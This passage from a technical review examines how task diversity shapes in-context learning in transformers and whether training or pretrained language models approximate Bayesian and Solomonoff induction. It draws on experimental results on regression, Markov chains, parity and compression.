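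The researchers then kept the number of tasks fixed and trained on two or four times as many sequences. Below a threshold between 2^14 and 2^15 tasks, the extra training brought the transformer closer to the memorising solution, as one would expect. Above the threshold, it brought the transformer closer to ridge regression. Even in the shortest of these runs, with 128 million sequences, each of 2^15 tasks came up about 3,900 times, so the transformer had ample opportunity to learn the individual tasks, and doing so would have reduced its loss.

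The threshold depended on the network and the problem. For a smaller transformer, with half as many layers and half the width, it lay between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks. In 8, 16 and 32 dimensions it was roughly 2^14, 2^15 and 2^16 tasks respectively. This growth is slow compared with that of the number of tasks needed to cover the whole family, which grows exponentially with the dimension. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse.

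One possible explanation is that the transformer stores all the training tasks, but only approximately. Raventós and colleagues tested this with a modified memorising predictor that replaces each stored task with a normal distribution around it. Even with the width that worked best on new tasks, this predictor was less accurate than the transformer.

"Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression" calls the network's behaviour above the task-diversity threshold non-Bayesian because it departs from the exact Bayesian predictor for the training tasks. Ridge regression, which the network approximates above the threshold, is also a Bayesian predictor, but its prior includes tasks absent from training. The experiment therefore shows that the sampling frequencies in training did not fully determine the network's prior, although the KL argument implies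 that they would at the minimum of the training loss. It doesn't show that the network stopped updating like a Bayesian.

The comparison also used only point predictions. Aswadi and colleagues show that two priors can lead to the same average prediction even though one puts most of the probability near that average and the other splits it between two separate values. Matching ridge regression's point predictions therefore doesn't establish that the network has the same uncertainty about the task.

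### How long generalisation lasts

Raventós and colleagues also followed the smaller transformer during training. With up to 2^10 tasks, it first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it. The step at which it came closest was proportional to the number of tasks raised to the power 0.47. Above the threshold, it had not moved away even after four times the usual training, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would after much longer training.

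Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, argue that it comes later. They trained transformers on regression, on urns of coloured balls and on a classification problem, varying the number of tasks and the length of training. They model each network's prediction as a weighted average of the memorising and generalising solutions. The logarithm of the ratio of the two weights is

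γN^(1−α) ΔL − C,

where N is the number of training steps, ΔL is the average advantage in loss of the memorising solution, and C is a penalty for its greater complexity. The constants γ and α describe how quickly evidence from the data builds up.

Early in training, the penalty on the memorising solution outweighs its lower loss, so the network generalises. The memorising and generalising solutions have equal weight when N reaches (C/(γΔL))^(1/(1−α)). With α = 0.5, doubling C/ΔL quadruples this N. Adding tasks raises the penalty, because the memorising solution has more to store, and also reduces that solution's advantage in loss. The length of the generalising phase therefore grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks.

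With three fitted constants, the model closely predicted the transformers' outputs, including under conditions left out of the fit. The average R², a measure of explained variance, was 0.97 for regression, and the average rank correlation was 0.97 for urns. Even with many tasks, the urn networks drifted slowly towards the memorising solution, contrary to the claim of Raventós and colleagues. But the model explains only how the weights of the two solutions change, not how a network learns either one. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) also explains the switch in regression by a changing trade-off between loss and complexity.

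In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found evidence for both possibilities, depending on the number of tasks. Each task is a ten-state Markov chain, and the network is a two-layer transformer. A predictor for such data can memorise the training chains or estimate each new chain from the sequence. In either case it can use how often each state occurs or how often one state follows another, which gives four possible strategies.

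All the networks began by predicting from how often states occur. What followed depended on two thresholds:

- Below the first threshold, the network went on to memorise the chains and never predicted new chains well.
- Between the two thresholds, it learned to estimate transitions in new chains, then lost this ability as it memorised the training chains.
- Above the second threshold, it should keep the general solution however long training continues.

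According to Gibson and colleagues, the first threshold depends on which of two circuits forms faster during training. A circuit here is a group of connected components that carries out one strategy. The second threshold occurs when the network no longer has the capacity to reliably store and retrieve the individual chains. This would be a failure of realisability that helps prediction on new tasks.

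The second threshold is an extrapolation, because no one can observe a phase that lasts forever. Between the thresholds, the duration of the general phase was roughly proportional to 1/d², where d is the difference between the number of chains and the second threshold. Gibson and colleagues therefore infer that the duration becomes infinite at the threshold. In the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, however, it stays finite as long as memorising has any advantage in loss.

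Other results also suggest that capacity matters. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorised more, and Raventós and colleagues found that the threshold for their small transformer rose when they made it deeper or wider. But widening their larger transformer had no effect, so capacity may not be the only limit.

### How much data specialisation needs

These accounts leave out the minimum number of training sequences needed to learn the individual tasks. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) calculated this number for a simple model of documents in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*. Each document has one hidden topic, and its words are independent draws from that topic's word frequencies. The topics are fixed, and a corpus contains a limited number of documents.

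For a new topic, the best predictor adds one to the count of each word so far and divides by the total. For the training topics, the best predictor also knows their word frequencies and has only to infer which topic a document has. To learn those frequencies, a network must estimate one free parameter fewer per topic than there are words. Cagnetta and Christensen show that even an ideal Bayesian learner's excess loss per word is approximately

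number of free parameters / (2 × number of training words), in nats.

A topic model with 512 topics and a vocabulary of 32 words has 15,872 parameters. A corpus of 12,800 documents with 128 words each contains about 1.6 million words, so the excess is about 0.005 nats per word. A hundredth of that corpus would provide about one training word per parameter, too few to learn the topics well.

The add-one rule is much easier to learn. Apart from the final division, it is a linear function of the word counts, and the amount of data needed to learn it doesn't depend on the number of topics. With many topics, a network can therefore learn the rule long before it has enough data to learn the topics. One-layer transformers followed this sequence as the corpus grew. Their loss on new topics first fell, then rose as they specialised, and the theory predicted the scale of both changes without fitted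 constants.

The same way of counting helps to interpret the regression experiments. A set of 2^15 tasks with eight coefficients each has about 262,000 parameters. The shortest runs provided two billion target values, or about 7,800 per parameter. By this standard there was ample data for memorisation, so the transformer's failure to memorise must have come mainly from optimisation or representation. Its roughly 1.6 million weights could perhaps hold the coefficients, but the network would also have to compare the examples with all the stored tasks in a single forward pass. One test would be to train the same network directly on the memorising solution's predictions. If it learned to match them, representation could not be the obstacle.

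Task diversity also affects generalisation in other solvable models. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the training loss falls steadily however many tasks there are, but the test loss rises during training if there are few tasks and falls if there are many. The training loss alone therefore doesn't show whether the test loss is rising or falling. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares networks that learn their own features with kernel methods, whose features are fixed. Both were trained on 1.2 million prompts spread over 24 to 192 tasks. More tasks narrowed the gap between performance on familiar and new tasks for both, but the kernel method became less accurate on familiar tasks as it improved on new ones.

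### Solutions that training misses or delays

Failing to reach the minimum can also hurt, because gradient descent may miss a solution that would predict better on every kind of task. This probably happened to the recurrent networks with a tape, which did poorly on Markov sources even though the tape could have held the counts that context tree weighting uses. A network benefits from writing a symbol to memory only if it also learns to find and use that symbol later. Until it does, writing useful symbols does little to reduce the loss.

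We can calculate how weak the training signal is for parity. Suppose each line of data contains 40 random bits followed by a label, which records whether the number of ones at certain hidden positions is even. A small network can represent this rule. A program for it needs about 40 bits to list the positions, so M's regret on a long stream of such lines is at most about 40 bits plus a constant. Ordinary linear algebra can also find the positions from slightly more than 40 lines.

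Gradient descent has to find the positions from correlations. The label-dependent part of the log-loss gradient for a given weight is the correlation between the label and g, the rate at which the network's output score changes with that weight. There are 2^40 possible sets of positions, each defining a labelling rule, and the labels from any two rules are uncorrelated. By Parseval's identity, the squared correlations of g with all these rules add up to no more than the average of g². For a typical rule, the squared correlation is therefore at most about a trillionth of that average, and distinguishing it from sampling noise would take around a trillion lines for a single update.

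If the rule involves only three of the 40 positions, there are 9,880 possibilities, and the signal can be large enough to detect with thousands of lines. The difficulty therefore depends on the number of rules that gradient descent must distinguish, even when each rule is easy to represent. *From Approximation to Emergence* discusses parity in its coverage of lower bounds for statistical-query algorithms, which learn only from averages over the data.

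Parity is an extreme example of a sensitive function, one whose value often changes when a single input symbol changes. If a network uses all but one of the relevant bits, its best prediction is still 50 per cent, so a nearly correct solution does not reduce the loss. When a network estimates a coin's bias, by contrast, even a rough count improves its predictions. This difference may help to explain why transformers did so badly at telling whether the number of b's is even. However, the calculation above applies to a typical hidden set, and an architecture may happen to suit a particular rule. For example, a recurrent network needs only two memory states to track whether a count is even.

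In other cases training finds the solution, but only after a long plateau in the loss. In Gibson and colleagues' Markov-chain experiments, the loss levelled off while the network used only state frequencies, then dropped abruptly when it learned to use transitions. If every set of transition probabilities is equally likely, a predictor that uses only frequencies has a loss of roughly 3.3 bits per symbol on a ten-state chain, and one given the true transition probabilities has a loss of about 2.8.

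Predicting from transitions requires both layers of the transformer. The first layer adds information about the previous state to each position. The second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and retrieves the states that followed them. Neither step helps much without the other, which probably contributes to the plateau. Gibson and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer without the layers that process each position separately. Their analysis explains the abrupt drop and predicts how the time before the drop depends on sequence length. They confirmed this prediction in a standard transformer.

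A plateau makes it hard to tell whether a network has failed or needs more training. The networks with a tape might have learned to use it with longer training or a different starting point.

### Theorems on generalisation in context

In *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*, Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026) construct weights that make a transformer approximate the posterior mean and variance for Gaussian process regression, in which the tasks are random smooth functions. The transformer does this by gradient descent within its forward pass, then converts the mean and variance into probabilities for a set of intervals. The error bounds depend on the number of attention layers and the width of the intervals. They limit the representation part of the gap, but the theorem doesn't show that training would find these weights.

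*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* bounds the Bayes gap, the average squared distance from the Bayesian prediction, for transformers whose attention gives equal weight to all examples. If the network has m features and trains on N prompts of p examples each, the bound is, up to constants and logarithms,

m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N,

where α is a constant and d is the effective dimension of the problem. The first term covers representation and shrinks as the network grows. The other two cover the finite sample. Of these, m/(pN) grows with the network, because more features require more data to fit, while 1/N does not depend on the network's size.

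For example, suppose 2α/d = 1 and the network trains on a million prompts with 100 examples each. The bound is then lowest at m = 10,000, where the first two terms are both 0.0001. Doubling m would halve the first term and double the second. Increasing p doesn't change the last term, so longer prompts can't fully replace more prompts.

The paper's proof uses standard learning theory across prompts and a separate theory of sequential data within each prompt, so it needs weaker assumptions about the data than earlier Bayesian analyses. From this the paper concludes that pretraining can drive a network towards the Bayesian predictor. But the bound has no term for optimisation, so it doesn't cover a network that stays on a plateau. Equal attention is also a strong restriction, since the second layer in the Markov-chain transformers had to pick out particular earlier positions.

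The bound also assumes that the test inputs resemble those in training. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* shows that a change in the input distribution adds a penalty to the Bayes gap proportional to the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions. This distance measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The change adds no penalty to the posterior variance, because that depends only on the task distribution and the context length of the new problem.

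## Training itself as induction over weights

The KL argument describes the best possible trained network. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* notes that the argument does not predict the course of training. Some researchers also claim that training is itself a form of induction. On this view, the data are the whole training set, the hypotheses are settings of the weights, and training favours simple settings much as Solomonoff's predictor favours short programs.

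### Two claims that can come apart

The in-context claim is that a trained network does approximately Bayesian, and ideally universal, prediction within each sequence. The training claim is that training does something similar over the dataset. The prior within a sequence is the task distribution, so it depends on the data, whereas the prior for training depends on the network's architecture and how its weights are initialised.

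A network that predicts ten coin flips could be exactly Bayesian within each sequence without any training. A programmer could calculate the KT estimator's probability for each of the 1,023 possible histories and set the weights by hand to reproduce them. Conversely, training could be perfect Bayesian inference over the weights, with a strong preference for simple settings, and still produce a network that learns nothing within a sequence. This would happen if every training sequence came from the same coin, which lands on 1 with probability 0.9. Training would correctly infer the coin's bias, and the network would give a 1 a probability of 0.9 after every history, even after nine 0s in a row.

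Young's version of Solomonoff induction, with weights on universal machines, is an ideal counterpart to training on a dataset. Ordinary Solomonoff induction could treat the training documents as one long sequence, but their order would then become part of the data. If the documents were sorted alphabetically, the predictor would learn the sorting too.

### Random weights and simple functions

Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Kamaludin Dingle, Chris Mingard and colleagues argue that an untrained network with randomly chosen weights is much more likely to compute a simple function than a complex one. This tendency, called simplicity bias, is the starting point of one argument for the training claim.

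A small network with seven binary inputs and 40 hidden units shows the effect. The hidden units' outputs are never negative, and the network answers 1 if a weighted sum of them is positive and 0 otherwise. There are 128 possible inputs and therefore 2^128 possible functions. If we draw the weights independently from a distribution symmetric around zero, all 40 weights in the final sum are negative with probability 2^−40, and the network then answers 0 to every input. So this constant function has a probability of at least 2^−40, whereas the average probability across all functions is 2^−128.

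A general argument links probability to program length. Let P(f) be the probability that random weights give the function f, and let a be the length of a program that describes the network and the way of drawing its weights. This program can list all the functions with their probabilities and assign each one a codeword of about log₂ 1/P(f) bits. The codeword and the program together describe f, so K(f) is at most about log₂ 1/P(f) + a. Rearranging gives, up to a constant factor,

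P(f) ≤ 2^(a − K(f)).

Functions much more complex than the network's description must therefore be improbable. For the small network the bound is uninformative, because any function of seven bits can be described in little more than 128 bits, and the network's description could easily be longer than that.

The inequality also doesn't imply that every simple function is probable. Parity, for example, has a short program, but a single unit that compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold can't compute it.

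Which functions count as simple also depends on the architecture. Suppose we give the small network a fixed last step that flips its answer whenever the input contains an odd number of ones. Parity now has the probability that the constant function had before, at least 2^−40, and the constant function has parity's old probability. The prior in universal induction depends on the choice of universal machine in the same way. An architecture's simplicity bias helps prediction only if the functions it favours resemble those that produce the data.

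### A bound for Bayesian learning over weights

If training were Bayesian inference with these random weights as its prior, the mixture argument would give it a guarantee. The argument is easiest to see for a machine that runs all programs of exactly L bits, with limits on time and memory. Each program assigns probabilities to the labels of a series of inputs and has a prior weight of 2^−L.

Suppose a good predictor has a program of k bits and the machine ignores any bits after it. The remaining L − k bits can take any values, so 2^(L−k) of the L-bit programs make the same predictions. Since all L-bit programs have equal weight, the combined weight of these is 2^−k. By the mixture inequality, the total log loss of the Bayesian average over all programs is at most k bits higher than this predictor's, however many labels there are. Short programs get more combined weight because more L-bit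 programs begin with them.

The good predictor need not be the true source, which may take too long to run. If a fast program loses 0.02 bits per label more than the source, the Bayesian average loses at most 0.02 bits per label more than the source, plus k bits in total. Moving to another machine adds the length of a translation program to the bound, if the new machine allows enough extra time and memory for the translation.

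In a network, the volume of weight settings that compute a function plays the role of the number of copies. Suppose a network has 20 weights of 16 bits each, and it computes a certain function whenever three of them have particular values. The function occupies a fraction 2^−48 of all settings, so it counts as a 48-bit hypothesis, even though specifying every weight would take 320 bits.

Real weights rarely have to be exact. Let w* be a setting that predicts well, and let v(ε) be the fraction of all settings whose log-loss is within ε bits of w*'s on every possible input and label. After n labels, each of these settings has given the data at least 2^−nε times the probability that w* gave them. Keeping only their contribution to the Bayesian average shows that

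total loss of the average ≤ total loss of w* + nε + log₂ 1/v(ε).

We are free to choose ε. A larger ε allows more extra loss on each label but makes the hypothesis larger, so specifying it takes fewer bits. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian learning in networks and similar models, describes how such volumes shrink as ε decreases. For small ε they are roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. With λ = 50 and n = 10,000, the best choice is ε ≈ 0.0072. If v(ε) is exactly ε^50, the bound on the extra loss is then 72 + 356 = 428 bits, or 0.043 bits per label. A network can have millions of weights and still have a small λ, because many changes to its weights barely affect its output.

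Singular learning theory usually assumes that all inputs come independently from one distribution, and it measures closeness to w* by the average error over that distribution. The bound above doesn't need this assumption, so it still holds if the inputs change abruptly halfway through. But the bound requires settings to match w* on every input that might occur, which makes v(ε) smaller. It is an open question whether v(ε) still follows a power law under this stricter condition.

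We also don't know whether a network's weights provide anything like the Solomonoff prior. A program can simulate a network, so induction over programs can't do much worse than induction over weights, given enough time and memory. For the converse to hold, a k-bit program would have to occupy about 2^−k of the network's possible weight settings. An architecture that can't run programs can't meet this requirement. One that can run them may still fail, because the weights a program doesn't use must not affect the computation, whatever their values, and this is hard to arrange.

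### Gradient descent and Bayesian averaging

The bound applies to an average over all settings of the weights, with each setting weighted by how well it has predicted so far. Gradient descent follows a single path and stops at one setting. It may never come near a region that contains most of the posterior probability.

The hidden parity rule from the discussion of optimisation shows how much worse gradient descent can do than a Bayesian average over a network's settings. Suppose that a fraction 2^−2,000 of the settings computes the right rule for 40 random bits. The Bayesian average then loses at most 2,000 bits in total, so its best guess is wrong at most 2,000 times. Gradient descent would need around a trillion lines for a single useful update.

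On other problems, training behaves more like Bayesian inference. The formula Wurgaft and colleagues fitted to their transformers balances the loss of two solutions against a penalty for complexity, as Bayes' rule does. But in exact Bayesian inference the evidence grows in proportion to the amount of data N, whereas in their formula it grows as N^(1−α), with α fitted to the experiments. This result supports a loose version of the training claim for the tasks they studied, though the formula describes the behaviour of gradient descent without deriving it.

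### Prequential coding

Another way to assess the training claim is to measure how much a network has learned, in bits, without assuming that its training is Bayesian. Prequential coding does this by turning the losses during training into the length of a message. A sender encodes the first block of data with the untrained network. The receiver decodes the block, and both then train identical copies of the network on it, using the same random numbers. They repeat this for each later block with the newly trained copies, so the sender never has to send the weights.

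Here is an invented example with 8,000 binary symbols:

| Symbols | Loss per symbol (bits) | Length of the message (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 0.8 | 800 |
| 2,001–4,000 | 0.6 | 1,200 |
| 4,001–8,000 | 0.5 | 2,000 |

The message takes 5,000 bits, plus a fixed number for the training program. If the final network loses 0.45 bits per symbol, it would have needed 3,600 bits for the same amount of data. The other 1,400 bits are needed because the network is still learning as it encodes the data. Sending the trained weights instead would take far more bits, since 10,000 weights of 16 bits each come to 160,000 bits, 20 times the length of the uncompressed data.

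*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* reports that Blier and Ollivier found prequential codes for deep networks to be shorter than codes that send the weights first. A network with many weights can therefore still describe its data briefly. The review also reports that Bornschein and colleagues measured how quickly networks reach short code lengths, and that the curves resemble those of a Bayesian mixture. It takes the resemblance as a sign that gradient descent implicitly selects simple models first. The resemblance is fairly weak evidence for this, however, because any learner that improves quickly at first and slowly later will produce a similar curve.

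The code length also depends on the optimiser. If labels follow a hidden parity rule and the network never learns it, each label takes one bit to encode, even though a short program can compute the rule. Ordinary training lowers the loss of the current weights at each update. It does not minimise the code length, which is the sum of losses that earlier weights have already incurred. When training passes over the same data several times, only the loss on each example before the network has trained on it counts towards the code length.

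Within a single sequence, by contrast, training does minimise the sum of the losses. This sum is the prequential code length of the sequence, with in-context learning in place of weight updates. Elmoznino and colleagues therefore interpret next-symbol training as a pressure towards simple in-context learners. A network that relies too heavily on a few observations incurs a higher loss. For example, if it predicts using the frequency of ones so far, it gives another 1 a probability of 1 after a single 1, and its loss is infinite if a 0 follows. The KT estimator gives that 0 a probability of 0.25, so its loss is two bits.

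This supports the in-context claim rather than the training claim, and "simple" has a restricted meaning here. By the KL argument, the best in-context learner gives more weight to whatever was common in training, so it favours short programs only if the task distribution gives them more probability. If most training sequences came from a coin whose bias has a thousand patternless decimals, the network would predict with that bias from the first flip.

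### Description-length objectives for transformers

A training objective can reward simple weights directly, rather than relying on training to favour them. The minimum description length principle does this by choosing the model that minimises the total length of a two-part message, made up of the model and then the data encoded with it. The length of the second part is the log-loss. Under this objective, memorising a finite sample of coin flips gives no advantage, because describing the memorised flips in the weights takes about as many bits as it saves in encoding the data.

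The difficulty is how to count the bits in the weights. Any prior α over weight settings h gives a length, −log₂ α(h), and a poor choice of α can make a simple function look complex. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, prove that transformers have a family of priors without this defect. As the limits on time and memory grow, the shortest two-part message for any dataset comes within a constant of

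min over f of [ K(f) + the log-loss of f on the data ],

where f ranges over all computable functions.

Shaw and colleagues prove this by construction. They use ALTA, a compiler that turns symbolic programs into transformer weights, to make the attention and other layers act as an interpreter for a universal machine. Extra input vectors at the start of the sequence hold the machine's program. The number of layers grows with the time limit, and the number of extra vectors grows with the memory limit. Under the prior, a parameter setting that encodes a k-bit program then has a length of k bits.

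Shaw and colleagues caution that the guarantee is only a worst-case bound, since emulating a Turing machine step by step wastes a transformer's ability to calculate in parallel. The constant can also be large compared with a real dataset. When their construction stores the program in the ordinary weight matrices instead of extra input vectors, the number of weights grows with the square of the program's length. This growth is one reason to doubt that a uniform prior over ordinary weights behaves like the Solomonoff prior.

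Gradient descent can't use this prior, because it allows only settings that encode a program. Shaw and colleagues therefore construct a smoother objective with the same kind of guarantee. Training adjusts a distribution over each weight instead of a single number, and the penalty for a weight is the KL divergence from the prior to this distribution. The prior for a group of weights is a mixture of several bell curves, which keeps the penalty low when many weights share a few values. A weight that doesn't affect the output can keep the prior's distribution, so its penalty is zero. As in the bound on Bayesian learning, a function therefore has a low penalty if many settings compute it.

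They tested this objective on parity, using a transformer that they had programmed by hand with ALTA for comparison:

| Starting weights | Objective | Cost of weights (bits) | Log-loss in training (bits) | Accuracy outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Log-loss only | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Programmed | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

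All three networks were perfect on the training inputs, but only the programmed one could handle longer sequences. It also had by far the lowest description length, so the objective ranked the solutions correctly. Gradient descent from random weights did not find this short solution and ended at one whose description was more than 3,000 times as long.

Parity is unusually hard to learn by gradient descent, but the problem also appeared when a two-layer network only had to copy its input. There the learned prior collapsed into a single peak, whereas the hand-built solution used several narrow ones. Shaw and colleagues suggest this collapse as one possible cause of the problem and propose looking for better optimisers or other objectives. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* cites their work for analysing how description-length objectives drive networks to learn algorithmic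 structure. The theorem covers only the minimum of such an objective, and training did not reach that minimum in these experiments.

### Building the weights into the machine

Ordinary language models train on log-loss, without a term for the length of their weights. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue that this is already enough to approximate the Solomonoff prior. Their proof turns a trained network into a set of programs:

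1. For any text x, write a program that contains the network's weights, the arithmetic code of x under the network, the number of decoding steps and a random seed. The program recovers x and then lets the network continue it.
2. Since the weights are the same for every text, move them out of the program and into the universal machine.
3. Add up 2^−length over all seeds for the programs that remain. Call the sum M̄(x).

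These programs are among those that contribute to M(x), so M̄(x) can't exceed M(x). A lower log-loss shortens the arithmetic code and raises M̄(x). Wan and Mei conclude that training moves M̄ towards M.

The second step undermines this conclusion. M is now the Solomonoff prior of a machine that contains the trained network, so the target changes with every update. A network that had memorised its training text could encode that text in almost no bits and would count as an excellent approximation, because the text stored in its weights no longer adds to the program's length. One model in the experiments has about seven billion weights, which take about 112 billion bits at 16 bits each. This adds little to the description of a corpus of a hundred trillion bits, but it would make up nearly all of the description of a single prompt.

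The inequality M̄(x) ≤ M(x) is also no evidence that M̄ is close to M, since the same construction works for any computable predictor, including one that gives every symbol the same probability. This is another case of Sterkenburg's objection that a suitable machine can make any computable predictor count as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor.

Wan and Mei's second theorem states that the network's next-symbol probabilities approximate M's. They show that M̄'s probabilities are proportional to the network's, which follows from how they built M̄. But the inequality between M̄ and M doesn't establish that their predictions are close. Suppose M assigns probability 0.4 to the history h, 0.3 to h followed by 1, and 0.1 to h followed by 0, while M̄ assigns the same strings 0.1, 0.01 and 0.09. M̄ never exceeds M on these strings, but the probability of a 1 after h is 0.75 under M and 0.1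 under M̄.

According to Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, a later version of Wan and Mei's argument explicitly assumes that M̄ is already close to M. Zenil and colleagues object that log-loss only fits the conditional probabilities that the data supply and doesn't by itself weight programs by their length. This is correct for log-loss alone, but it is compatible with Grau-Moya and colleagues' result on the universal limit, where random programs generate the training sequences and the weighting therefore comes from the data.

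Wan and Mei also offer experimental support. They reasoned that a Solomonoff predictor should learn most from the examples it predicts worst, and tested this on three text classification tasks with four language models. In all 12 comparisons, prompts with examples on which the model had been least confident of the right answer gave higher accuracy than prompts with its most confident examples, with gains of 0.1 to 13.5 percentage points. However, examples that a model already predicts confidently carry little new information for almost any learner, and the experiment had no comparison with randomly chosen examples. The models' weights also stayed fixed throughout, so the test provides no evidence about training, although Young describes it as fine-tuning.

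## Whether large language models fit the account

A large language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in human-written text. The KL argument applies to it as to any sequence predictor, so the distribution that produced the text achieves the lowest possible expected log-loss. Nobody can write this distribution down, so researchers can't compare the model's predictions with an exact Bayesian answer. They have had to rely on indirect evidence, mainly how well the models compress data unlike their training text and how their predictions change as evidence accumulates.

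### The claim and its weaker versions

*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, which mostly reviews its authors' own work, concludes that large pretrained models are best understood as amortised Bayesian predictors that approximate Solomonoff induction. It starts from the theorem that random programs can be drawn from almost any distribution and the resulting mixture will still be universal. From this it argues that collecting diverse code, mathematics and literature amounts to training on a "highly biased but approximately universal distribution". It concedes that the approximation gap is still large and will never be zero.

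The claim that a large language model approximates universal induction has two parts. The first is that the model approximates the Bayesian mixture over whatever sources produced its training text. The KL argument supports this to the extent that training succeeds. The second is that this mixture is close to the Solomonoff prior M. Whether it is close depends on what the text contains.

Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, propose that transformers approximate Solomonoff induction more closely than any other existing sequence prediction method. They argue from earlier results and report no new experiments. They first argue that neural networks can emulate any Turing machine. They then appeal to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a randomly initialised network contains small subnetworks that, when trained alone, can do as well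 as the whole network. Training might then strengthen the useful subnetworks, much as Bayes' rule gives more weight to the programs that fit the data.

They also suggest that a network could represent a Bayesian mixture if each of its weights were the average of the corresponding weights in networks that emulate different machines. But averaging networks' weights doesn't generally average their predictions. For example, a network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another returns the input unchanged if both weights are 1 or both are −1. Averaging the predictions of those two networks would also return the input, but averaging their weights gives a network that always returns zero. The lottery ticket argument has a gap too. The subnetworks do well only after training, so their existence doesn't show that a random network already contains every program.

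Young and Witbrock discuss evidence against their hypothesis, including transformers that failed on sequences longer than those in training. They therefore suggest weaker alternatives, in which a transformer might resemble a Solomonoff predictor with limited memory, or a Bayesian mixture over simpler machines such as finite automata. These fit the known limits of transformers better, but a mixture over finite automata isn't universal. For example, no finite automaton can print a 1 at every square-numbered position and 0s elsewhere, so the mixture's regret bound doesn't cover that sequence.

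### Text as a task distribution

In the coin experiments, a researcher chose the tasks and their frequencies, but nobody does this for text. The "task" behind a document could be its language, its subject, its author's style or the facts it describes, and *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* acknowledges that a definition of a task for internet text "remains elusive". The KL argument holds without such a definition, because the loss depends only on the overall distribution of documents. Supporting the universal claim, however, requires establishing which sources have weight in that distribution, and how much.

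Let ξ be the distribution of text. It is universal in the required sense if some constant c satisfies

ξ(x) ≥ 2^−c M(x) for every sequence x.

The loss of ξ then exceeds that of M by at most c bits on any sequence. Having many different sources isn't enough to ensure this, because even a trillion would leave out infinitely many computable ones.

The probabilities of human text must stay within a constant factor of M's, and they probably don't. People rarely publish the output of arbitrary short programs, and *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* accepts that even vast collections of human text don't cover the outputs of all programs. People could arguably write anything, including the output of any program, so that no sequence has probability zero. But the example of the input-copying machine showed that positive probabilities are not enough.

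In principle, a very small share of program output would be enough to make the text distribution universal. If one document in 2^30 (about a billion) were a sample from M, the inequality would hold with c = 30. But a trained network could predict such rare documents badly with almost no increase in its average loss, so a universal text distribution would not guarantee that the network predicts program outputs well.

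A more plausible ideal for a language model is M conditioned on the whole training corpus. It would predict human writing well and would still be universal, because some programs that fit the corpus print it and then run an arbitrary other program, and these keep a share of the weight. Training on text does not similarly equip a network to predict sequences unlike text. A model could therefore come close to this ideal on ordinary documents and be far from it on other sequences.

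Language models often cope with unfamiliar material. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* gives two possible explanations. The training text may be broad enough to cover tasks that seem new, or the architecture may generalise well beyond the text. The KL argument explains only the first kind of success, and nobody has yet separated the two. The review also cites work by Chan and colleagues, who found that in-context learning emerges only if the data have certain properties, such as burstiness (an item that has occurred once is likely to occur again soon).

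### Compressing images and speech

If text training produces a general predictor, the model should also compress data that are not text. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues tested this in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) with Chinchilla, a family of language models trained mainly on text. They split a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech into 2,048-byte pieces. The model predicted each piece separately with fixed weights, and arithmetic coding used those predictions to compress the data.

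The models accept only text, so the researchers had to convert each pixel or sound sample into one of 128 characters. A byte has 256 possible values, so they removed the last bit of each byte and stored that bit uncompressed. These bits alone take up 12.5 per cent of the original size, which puts the models at a disadvantage. But the researchers had only the model's 100 most probable tokens at each step and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one, which slightly lowers the measured loss.

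The table gives compressed size as a percentage of original size. The conventional programs LZMA2, PNG and FLAC compressed each dataset as a whole, while the neural networks worked on the short pieces. PNG is designed for images and FLAC for sound.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Images, counting the model's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 57.9 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 58.5 |
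| FLAC | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 61.9 |
| Transformer trained on Wikipedia, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 216.5 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion weights | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 | 262.2 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,048.0 |

Published figures for the largest model differ. The abstract of *Language Modeling Is Compression* still gives 43.4 per cent for images and 16.4 per cent for speech, but the paper's results table gives 48.0 and 21.0. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* uses the table's figures.

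By either set of figures, the largest model compressed images and speech better than the specialised programs. It was trained on web text, code and books, so it probably had little direct experience of either, though Delétang and colleagues can't rule out that some websites contained images or sound encoded as text. In a separate measurement, the one-billion-weight Chinchilla model generally compressed better the further it got into a sequence, as expected if it adapts to the data in context. As a check on the method, none of the models compressed random data.

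Model size affects how well a transformer compresses data. The small transformer trained only on Wikipedia doubled the size of the images, because it assigned high probability to text and so incurred a large loss on almost every pixel. The one-billion-weight Chinchilla model compressed images less well than the conventional programs did, but it compressed speech better.

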